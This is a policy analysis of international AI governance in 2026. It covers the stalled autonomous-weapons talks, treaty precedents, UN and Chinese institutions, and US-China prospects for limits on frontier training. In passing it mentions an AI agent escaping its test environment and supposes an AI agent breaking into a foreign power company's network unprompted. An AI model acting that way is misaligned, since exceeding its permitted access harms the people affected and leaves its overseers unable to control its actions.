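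Russia could have let other states negotiate a protocol and then declined to join. It probably objected because a treaty can also put pressure on states that don't join. Other governments would start to treat the weapons as illegitimate, and companies and allies might become reluctant to supply them.

There is a serious argument for keeping the consensus rule. Japan told the UN in 2024 that effective rules need the participation of states with advanced technology, and that it preferred non-binding rules. Russia and North Korea opposed the October 2026 resolution and China abstained, so a treaty without them would restrict Japan but not its neighbours. The United States adds that governments can apply a non-binding text without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changes. But consensus has not produced rules that restrain the major powers either. The CCW last added restrictions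 on a weapon in 1996, when it did so for landmines, and its 2003 protocol deals mostly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

### Negotiating without the major powers

Governments have negotiated weapons bans outside the CCW before. The 1996 rules on landmines fell short of a ban, so Canada invited willing states to Ottawa that October and challenged them to sign a treaty by the end of 1997. They signed one 14 months later. After a CCW conference failed in 2006 to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, Norway began separate talks in February 2007, and governments signed a ban in December 2008. In both cases, states that opposed a ban could stay away but could not block it.

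The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but the landmine treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the United States almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991. The treaty helped without universal membership because a country that stops laying mines prevents the injuries those mines would have caused, whatever other countries do.

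The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions have lost members that felt threatened. Russia has used landmines extensively in Ukraine. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave the landmine treaty. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty. Ukraine has also used cluster munitions, which the United States supplied from 2023. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face this problem from the start, because its members would be giving up drones that Russia was free to build.

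The General Assembly offers a route between the two. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia never did and the United States never ratified it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could use their large majority in the same way. They would have a treaty sooner, and all UN members could take part, but they would have to write the text themselves because the CCW has not produced one.

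Compliance with a smaller treaty would also be difficult to check. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look identical, and a software update could turn one into the other. Members would have to rely mostly on records of attacks, rules for military purchases and evidence from the battlefield.

### What this means for frontier models

In September 2026, experts agreed on a description of the weapons that Russia and the United States both accepted, but the talks still failed eleven weeks later over whether to negotiate. This is evidence against the hope, sometimes held by supporters of a treaty on frontier models, that a precise technical text will persuade reluctant governments to negotiate. Governments could likewise accept a well-chosen compute threshold and still not agree to negotiate.

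The route taken on landmines would also work less well for frontier AI. If Belgium and Mexico banned large training runs, the risk from American and Chinese companies would barely change. A coalition could have more influence if it included the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which supply much of the equipment, memory and manufacturing behind AI chips. But all four depend on American technology or military support, so they would be unlikely to use that influence against Washington.

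Agreement could be easier to reach on frontier models than on autonomous weapons. Dozens of countries can build an autonomous drone, but only a few can train a leading model, which requires large data centres. A treaty that began with two governments would not need the agreement of 128. If each of the two had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that both would accept it would be about 98%. They may also find it easier to deal with each other directly, as Trump and Xi did when they reached an understanding on humans in military decisions. Either government could still veto the treaty, and both are among those that have held back on autonomous weapons.

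A powerful state can also gain by refusing limits, because an autonomous weapon mainly threatens the other side's soldiers and civilians. People who fear superintelligence believe that it would threaten the country that built it too. If American and Chinese leaders came to share that belief, their record on drones would not reliably predict which limits on superintelligence they would accept. So far they have acted as though falling behind is the larger danger.

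Even if governments wanted a treaty, they would need a faster process. If the expert group reports on time, a decision on whether the rules should be binding will come 14 years after the first informal meeting. If a compute threshold had been proposed at that meeting, better algorithms would have made it useless long before the decision.

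## What could a UN framework convention or an international AI agency do?

The leaders who called for international rules on AI in autumn 2026 wanted milder measures than MIRI's proposed halt. Some wanted a general UN convention, and others an agency to set standards and check that countries follow them. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Few of the proposals that followed were for binding law.

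### The requests of late 2026

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
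3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first 22 signatories represented the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan were not among them.

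*Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the Call as a demand for binding government oversight, but the Call's text mentions neither a treaty nor a legal duty. The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies, and it would take a law to make an unwilling company test its models. The third request also has a practical problem, because the institution would depend on developers to give testers access. A developer can calculate compute before training, but someone has to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

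Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went a little further on 26 September, telling the General Assembly that governments should consider every option, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested an institution to set common technical standards, citing the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates global telecommunications, and the IAEA as examples. He thought it was too late to call for a halt.

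A framework convention would be a binding treaty, so Singapore raised the possibility of binding law without formally requesting it. The day before the speech, Balakrishnan asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" at the Asia Society in New York, citing the treaties on the sea and the climate as examples, according to Prokerala's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026).

Türkiye made the clearest request for a treaty. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan told the Assembly on 22 September that a common legal framework was long overdue and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI, as Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*.

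António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked the same Assembly for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit that the UN hosted with the Barbadian government in Bridgetown, he urged member states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

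Guterres's "risk-management framework" may not be a framework convention. The best-known document with that name is a voluntary guide that a US standards agency published in 2023. Xinhua reported that when Guterres described his framework to the Security Council on 24 November, he used "legally binding" only for a separate instrument on autonomous weapons. He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

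| Proposal | Main request | Would it bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian Call, 21 September | Testing, common standards, and exploring a new institution | No |
| Türkiye, 22 September | A UN convention on AI | Yes |
| Singapore, 26 September | Exploring all options, including a framework convention | Only if the exploration led to a treaty |
| Guterres, 23 November | A risk-management framework within a year | Legal form left open |

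### What the UN already has

The UN could build on work it has already begun. In the Pact for the Future, a 2024 declaration, UN members agreed to create an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A General Assembly resolution set the terms for both in August 2025 and limited them to civilian AI.

The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ended without a negotiated agreement. Instead, the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. EJIL: Talk! found that governments did not share basic terms. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, but the statement by the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, did not mention human rights. A commitment seemed most likely on access to AI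 technology.

New York University's Center on International Cooperation argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the Dialogue is legitimate because every country takes part on equal terms, but that this breadth also makes agreement harder. At the next session, due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, new co-chairs should work towards common understandings on the most important subjects. That leaves two days of scheduled meetings before Guterres's deadline, so governments would have to do nearly all the work between sessions or elsewhere.

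The Scientific Panel has 40 members from around the world. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Each year the Panel summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but it may not tell governments which policies to adopt. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres announced the members and presented the Panel as the first fully independent global scientific body of its kind.

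Bengio and Ressa launched the Panel's preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Geneva session (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). According to a United Nations timeline, the report warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, either by itself or through misuse. It also found that the technology was moving faster than either scientific understanding or governments' ability to adapt. But the Panel cannot require companies to share information, and the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they release, so its assessments will tend to lag behind what a few companies already know.

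### How the climate convention tightened

The climate treaty that Balakrishnan mentioned has had more than thirty years to develop from general principles into specific duties. An intergovernmental panel of scientists published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, after 15 months of negotiation. They could move quickly because the text set no binding limit on emissions. Rich countries agreed to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels, and all parties agreed to report theirs.

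| Agreement | Adopted | In force | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | 1992 | 1994 | Principles, reporting and an annual conference |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1997 | 2005 | Binding limits for rich countries, 2008 to 2012 |
| Doha Amendment | 2012 | 2020 | A second set of limits, 2013 to 2020 |
| Paris Agreement | 2015 | 2016 | Targets that each country sets for itself and renews every five years |

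At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties decided that the original promises were inadequate and gave themselves two years to write a protocol. They also agreed that it would place no new duties on developing countries, including China and India. The US Senate responded in 1997 by voting 95 to 0 against joining any such agreement. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by rich countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. After the United States refused, the protocol's fate depended on Russia, which didn't ratify it until late 2004. The first binding limits applied in 2008, 16 years after governments adopted the convention.

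The second round went worse. The Doha Amendment did not come into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it was meant to regulate. By then governments had moved to the Paris Agreement, which took effect in less than a year because it lets each country choose its own target. Countries must submit a target and report progress, but have no legal duty to meet the target.

The climate treaties have had mixed results. All 36 countries that stayed in Kyoto's first round met their limits, but some did so by buying credits from others, and much of the reduction came from the earlier collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. Projected warming has fallen, however. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections pointed to between 3 and 3.5°C this century, and in 2025 the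 UN Environment Programme estimated 2.8°C under current policies. Cheaper solar panels and batteries explain part of that drop, and national policies adopted with the Paris targets in mind helped lower their prices. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the framework convention itself.

An AI convention that also took 16 years to reach its first limits would come too late to limit frontier models. MIRI assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. Over 16 years, that is a factor of 3¹⁶, or about 43 million. One of today's chips could then match a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a minute.

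The delay came partly from the climate convention's design. Its parties have never agreed on a voting rule for major decisions, so they work by consensus, whereas the ozone treaty's members can tighten existing limits by vote. An AI convention could avoid some of the delay if its first version contained one specific duty, such as reporting serious incidents, and a rule for changing technical annexes by majority vote. But the climate convention was quick to negotiate because it left these matters out, so governments would take longer to agree on a text that included them.

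### Four jobs for an agency

People who propose an international AI agency often mean quite different bodies. These are easier to compare by function, and each function below requires more of governments than the one before.

| Function | Existing example | What governments must accept | AI equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Findings they may dislike | UN Scientific Panel |
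| Standards | International Telecommunication Union | Common definitions and tests | Several bodies, with no common test for frontier models |
| Certification backed by trade rules | Safety audits of national aviation authorities | Lost business if they fail | None |
| Inspection | IAEA | Foreign officials at sensitive sites | None |

Scientific assessment is the easiest function to set up because it requires little from governments. Its influence depends on timing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes five to seven years over each full assessment, which would be too slow for AI. The UN's annual AI report is an improvement, but it could still miss several generations of models.

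Common standards would make the other functions possible. If one country tests whether a model can help design a pathogen and another tests only whether it gives offensive answers, their results cannot be compared. A standards body could write a common test and specify how much access testers need, but it could not force anyone to run the test, so some researchers want to tie standards to trade.

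*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new organisation that would set minimum standards and audit each country's regulator, which would supervise the companies. A country that passed would receive a certificate. Members would ban imports of products that used AI from uncertified countries, and would refuse to sell those countries specialised inputs such as advanced chips. The organisation would need far fewer inspectors than one that visited every laboratory, and a country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers.

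Aviation shows how one country can enforce standards set by a UN agency. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries' authorities meet the agency's safety standards. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico's did not, and it barred Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its full rating in September 2023. It responded because its airlines were losing business to American competitors that could still expand, not because a treaty body had punished it.

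Certification would be much harder to use against the countries that matter most for frontier AI. Mexico needed access to the American market, but the United States is both a huge market for AI and the leading supplier of models and chips. A group of certified countries that shut out American AI services would hurt its own companies first. The scheme would probably stop smaller countries from offering a refuge to careless developers, but it would do less to restrain a developer in California or Beijing whose government had declined to take part. Trade restrictions also might not affect a secret model that a company used only inside its own laboratory.

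Inspectors could examine such a model, as they examine nuclear material, but only if the host government consented and the verification methods worked. Inspection would also depend on weaker functions such as standard-setting, because inspectors need a standard to compare the evidence with. The institution proposed in the Finnish-Norwegian Call would combine standards with some form of verification, but the Call does not say who would verify compliance, what they could see or what would happen if a country failed to comply.

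### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has already persuaded governments to sign a treaty that creates an intergovernmental AI body. Twenty-nine states met in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 and signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia and most members of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that representatives of Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam attended a further signing on 31 July. By November the ministry counted 38 founding members.

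The organisation is not yet operating, because its agreement takes effect only after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify, according to the business news site Yicai, so two more ratifications were still needed.

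According to the international law professor Magliveras (2026), the agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO will match countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, help members build expertise, support open-source development, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. Its stated purposes include addressing AI risks, but none of its listed functions involves inspecting companies or limiting what they train. It therefore could not enforce a cap on frontier models without a new agreement.

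WAICO's voting rule is more flexible than the consensus rule that stalled the autonomous weapons talks. Two thirds of the members must attend. If they cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all of them voted, 18 could make a decision. China would have no formal veto, though it proposed the organisation and will host its headquarters. If only three states had ratified, two could hold a meeting, and both would have to agree.

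WAICO's funding may matter more than its voting rules. Members will pay contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, whose members belong to different payment classes. WAICO may also earn revenue from projects and, with its council's approval, accept money from companies and individuals. The agreement forbids contributions that would distort its purposes, but a Chinese AI company could help fund a project, then supply the technology for it and gain customers without breaking that rule.

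Magliveras thinks WAICO could become important because the UN's own bodies cannot produce binding law. If WAICO wrote common rules first, later UN negotiators would find it hard to ignore them. Any state can join, and current members have not had to choose between blocs. South Africa and Kenya, for example, signed the WAICO agreement before their presidents endorsed the Finnish-Norwegian Call. A poorer country can reasonably want both Chinese technology and independent testing of frontier models.

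### Too slow, too many, too weak?

The High Seas Treaty supports the complaint that treaties are slow. Talks lasted nearly two decades. The treaty then took another 28 months to go from opening for signature to taking effect, according to the dates in High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. A frontier AI model can stop being one of the best in less time than ratification alone took.

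Governments can act much faster when the duty is narrow and the danger has just become obvious. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days, and alarms at a Swedish power station helped reveal the disaster by detecting the fallout. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September. It needed only three states' consent and took effect in October, six months after the explosion. An AI treaty limited to reporting serious incidents could take effect as quickly, though it took a disaster to produce the nuclear convention. Both the Call and Guterres want governments to share information about such incidents.

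A new body might also duplicate existing ones. The G7, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the AI summits, the Council of Europe and now WAICO all work on AI rules. The UN's Scientific Panel also overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit and which Bengio also chairs. With so many forums, a government can choose the one with the weakest requirements. The Call's signatories seem to have anticipated this objection, since they ask states to build on existing mechanisms first. But none of these bodies both includes almost every country and can verify anything. A small secretariat that adopted tests from national AI safety institutes would add more than another annual conference.

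Weak powers are a more serious problem. A UN agency has only the powers its members grant it, and governments grant few over technology they consider strategic. Supporters can answer that a weak body sometimes gains powers, as the climate conference did when it moved from reporting to limits, or that markets can enforce its standards, as in aviation. Neither answer is very reassuring for frontier AI, because the climate process took 16 years to reach its first limits and market pressure works poorly on the country with the largest market. An agency without inspectors could still warn other governments about a dangerous model, which would be useful if they had defences to prepare.

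### Who would benefit?

Poorer countries worry that rich ones will write safety rules after securing the benefits for themselves. Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping", according to Jahangir and Hendrix. The Barbados summit centred on this concern. Prime Minister Mia Mottley argued that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power.

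Rich donors could afford such a pool. At 2025 prices, a thousand H100 chips would have cost about $31 million, excluding buildings and electricity. But these chips could reach MIRI's limit for banned training in about a month, so a treaty that both spread computing power and capped its use would need inspectors in more countries. If a treaty organisation owned the pools from the start, it could supply the chips on condition that it monitored the pools. Poorer countries would then get computing power sooner, and inspectors would know where the chips were.

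Donors would also have to keep their promises. In 2009 rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but by the OECD's count they first reached that amount in 2022. The delay gave developing countries a lasting reason to distrust later offers. An AI convention that imposed duties immediately but promised chips later would probably meet the same distrust.

Others object that treaties on future catastrophes distract from people whom AI is already harming, such as a teenager in a fake sexual image or a family that loses benefits because of a faulty system. The Dialogue has addressed these harms, and child protection was a recurring theme in the co-chairs' summary, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Some measures would help with both present harms and future catastrophes. A shared incident system could record cases in which a chatbot encouraged a child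 to self-harm or an AI agent escaped its test environment, and independent evaluators could examine a model for either problem.

A framework convention could put present harms and frontier risks in separate protocols, so that a dispute over one need not delay the other. But a small government with two or three AI specialists, who are also writing its domestic laws, still could not follow parallel negotiations in Geneva, New York and Shanghai. It would probably send them to whichever talks offered money and chips.

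## Would the United States and China accept binding limits?

An agreement on frontier models that left out either the United States or China would miss much of the development it was meant to control. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the UN scientific panel on AI's finding that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. American companies make the strongest models, while Chinese companies make the best ones with public weights. In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

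### The compute gap

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI by Cottier and Bye (2026), estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips. Cottier and Bye measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated which Huawei chips filled them. They give a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. Their central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

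This gap affects which limits each government could accept. Suppose, as before, that an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and that a whole site works on one training run. The two sites would then reach three possible limits in these times:

| Limit on a training run | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's draft treaty) | About 9 hours | About 37 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU's threshold for extra duties) | 3.6 days | 6 hours |
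| 10²⁷ FLOP (two other proposals) | About a year | 26 days |

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on training runs would at first restrict mainly American companies, so China could accept it more easily. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop frontier training in both countries. The United States would then lose the advantage of its larger data centres, and China would have to accept that the best existing models were American. Negotiators could therefore agree on all the principles of a treaty but disagree about where to set the limit.

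China is mainly short of chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and think American export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up. Electricity is less of a constraint. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put data centre capacity, including centres that do no AI work, at 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026 and more than 24 in China.

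Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put this at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the computing power of Horinger, and expected it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A treaty that counted only chips in China would miss this rented computing power.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

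Before President Trump visited Beijing in May, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). During the visit, Trump and President Xi Jinping still agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

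On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents that could affect national security, but he kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xi visited Washington a few days later. The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. Kratsios warned that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

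In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted them to "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

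Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of the agreement is unclear from his wording. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes a sentence in which he referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a tank without a human decision would violate a rule covering any military decision, but perhaps not one covering only major military actions.

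China's published account is vaguer still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and wanted AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention an understanding on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Until both governments publish the same text, the understanding is best treated as one official's description of a conversation.

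### What the incident channel lacks

Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network without being told to. The alert channel between the two governments exists for cases like this, but they have not said whether this one would qualify. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is unclear which incidents would justify an alert or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also have not announced a deadline for sending an alert, named the offices that would send and receive one, or said whether those offices would be staffed at night.

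The United States and the Soviet Union settled such details for missiles. In 1987 they agreed to set up centres that would exchange notifications around the clock, and in 1988 each promised at least 24 hours' notice before testing a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. A similar agreement on AI could require notice of the planned date and size of any training run above a compute threshold. Such a requirement would be easier to agree on than a definition of an incident.

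Staff and definitions would not guarantee that the other government answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel creates no known legal duty, so a government that hid an incident would at most break a political promise. Each government would also need rules requiring its companies to report incidents quickly.

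### The American position

Trump opposes limits on AI, arguing that slowing its development would help China catch up, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). When he agreed to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that keeping that lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, even a treaty that slowed both countries equally would be a loss.

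The administration has relied on voluntary measures at home. An executive order in June created a framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and ruled out mandatory licensing. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The administration plans to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

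The accord could provide practice in auditing, which a treaty would need, but a company could leave it without breaking any law, and the United States would have no obligation to China under it. Still, an American president who wanted to enforce a limit would already have some powers to do so. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, as the legal publication Lawfare described in October.

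Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Congress could override his veto only with two thirds of both houses, and it cannot negotiate a treaty for him.

If a president submitted a treaty, it would need 67 votes with all 100 senators present, and therefore support from both parties. The Senate approved New START by 71 to 26 in 2010, but rejected a ban on nuclear tests by 48 to 51 in 1999. Presidents often use an executive agreement instead, which can bind the country under international law without a two-thirds vote. Some executive agreements rest on the president's own authority, and others on approval by a simple majority in both houses, as a 1972 agreement with the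 Soviet Union on missile numbers did.

A US president could probably promise warnings or exchanges of test methods on presidential authority alone. A lasting cap on AI training by private companies would almost certainly need legislation. A later president could also easily abandon an agreement made without Congress. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that an AI agreement made this way would survive the next election.

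### The Chinese position

Chinese officials speak about AI risk more readily than Trump does. In Shenzhen, Xi called for human control, repeating a principle from China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion (very rapid improvement as AI systems develop their own successors) could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

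The essay shows that the party will allow its main journal to describe AI as a threat to humanity, which matters because officials look to such texts for guidance. But it does not commit the government to anything, and other official documents promote AI development and adoption. China's 2017 AI plan aims to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. A 2025 plan calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 90% adoption by the same year. A treaty could accommodate the adoption target by allowing the use of existing models, but it would be much harder to reconcile with leadership in developing new ones.

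China would probably also want concessions on chips. The 2023 initiative opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt AI supply chains, a clear reference to American export controls. Bessent kept those controls out of the September talks. This leaves China with little to gain from a cap, since it would have to limit its own training while the United States kept restricting its access to hardware. An American negotiator could reply that extra chips would make cheating easier. Selling chips only to monitored data centres might satisfy both sides, but neither government has publicly proposed it.

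Inspection is the other difficulty. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. They also think the United States has no incentive to restrict its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. China's objection is partly a technical problem, because the neutral data centres described earlier would let inspectors check a model without receiving its weights. The American objection is harder to solve with technology, and would weaken only if Washington came to want a limit on Chinese development that it could not obtain alone.

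The centre for AI governance at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more optimistic, calling the long-term prospects for cooperation promising after the May summit. China also has no equivalent of the US Senate's two-thirds vote on treaties. Its legislature voted to ratify the agreement on the new Shanghai AI organisation less than four months after governments signed it. Ratification is quick once the leadership decides, so the uncertainty is almost entirely about what the leadership wants.

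### What the companies want

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not call for an immediate halt. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

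In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation for frontier laboratories. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Even a modest limit, such as the waiting period, could reduce the American lead over China. If that lead is about six months, as the MIRI researchers estimated, one wait of 90 days would use up half of it. Several waits in a row could use up all of it unless Chinese companies also waited or progressed more slowly. Amodei has long supported strict controls on chip exports, which would protect the lead while American companies waited, but those controls also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

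According to the Axios article *AI leaders beg*, Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Part of the industry has also spent heavily against regulation. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports candidates who favour lighter rules, which puts Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive on different sides. Transformer found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterm elections and groups focused on safety did well, which may make politicians less afraid to support limits.

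The companies' support would help a treaty because they have the technical knowledge that inspectors need. But each chief executive's support depends on rivals slowing down too, and American legislation cannot bind Chinese companies.

### Starting with the two powers

A bilateral deal would need only two signatures to cover about 90% of the computing power in the UN panel's count. It could start with common tests and notice of large training runs, and leave any cap for later. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

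Three summits in 2026 have so far produced more ceremony than detail. Analysts cited in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from them. A consultant quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) expected the two sides to choose easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal could strain relations further.

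It would be good evidence for this route if the United States and China jointly published a definition of an incident, each named the offices responsible, and promptly answered a real alert. An offer to discuss chips and inspections together would be stronger evidence, because each government would be risking something valuable. If an AI incident spread from one country to the other and neither government used the channel, that would be strong evidence against this route.

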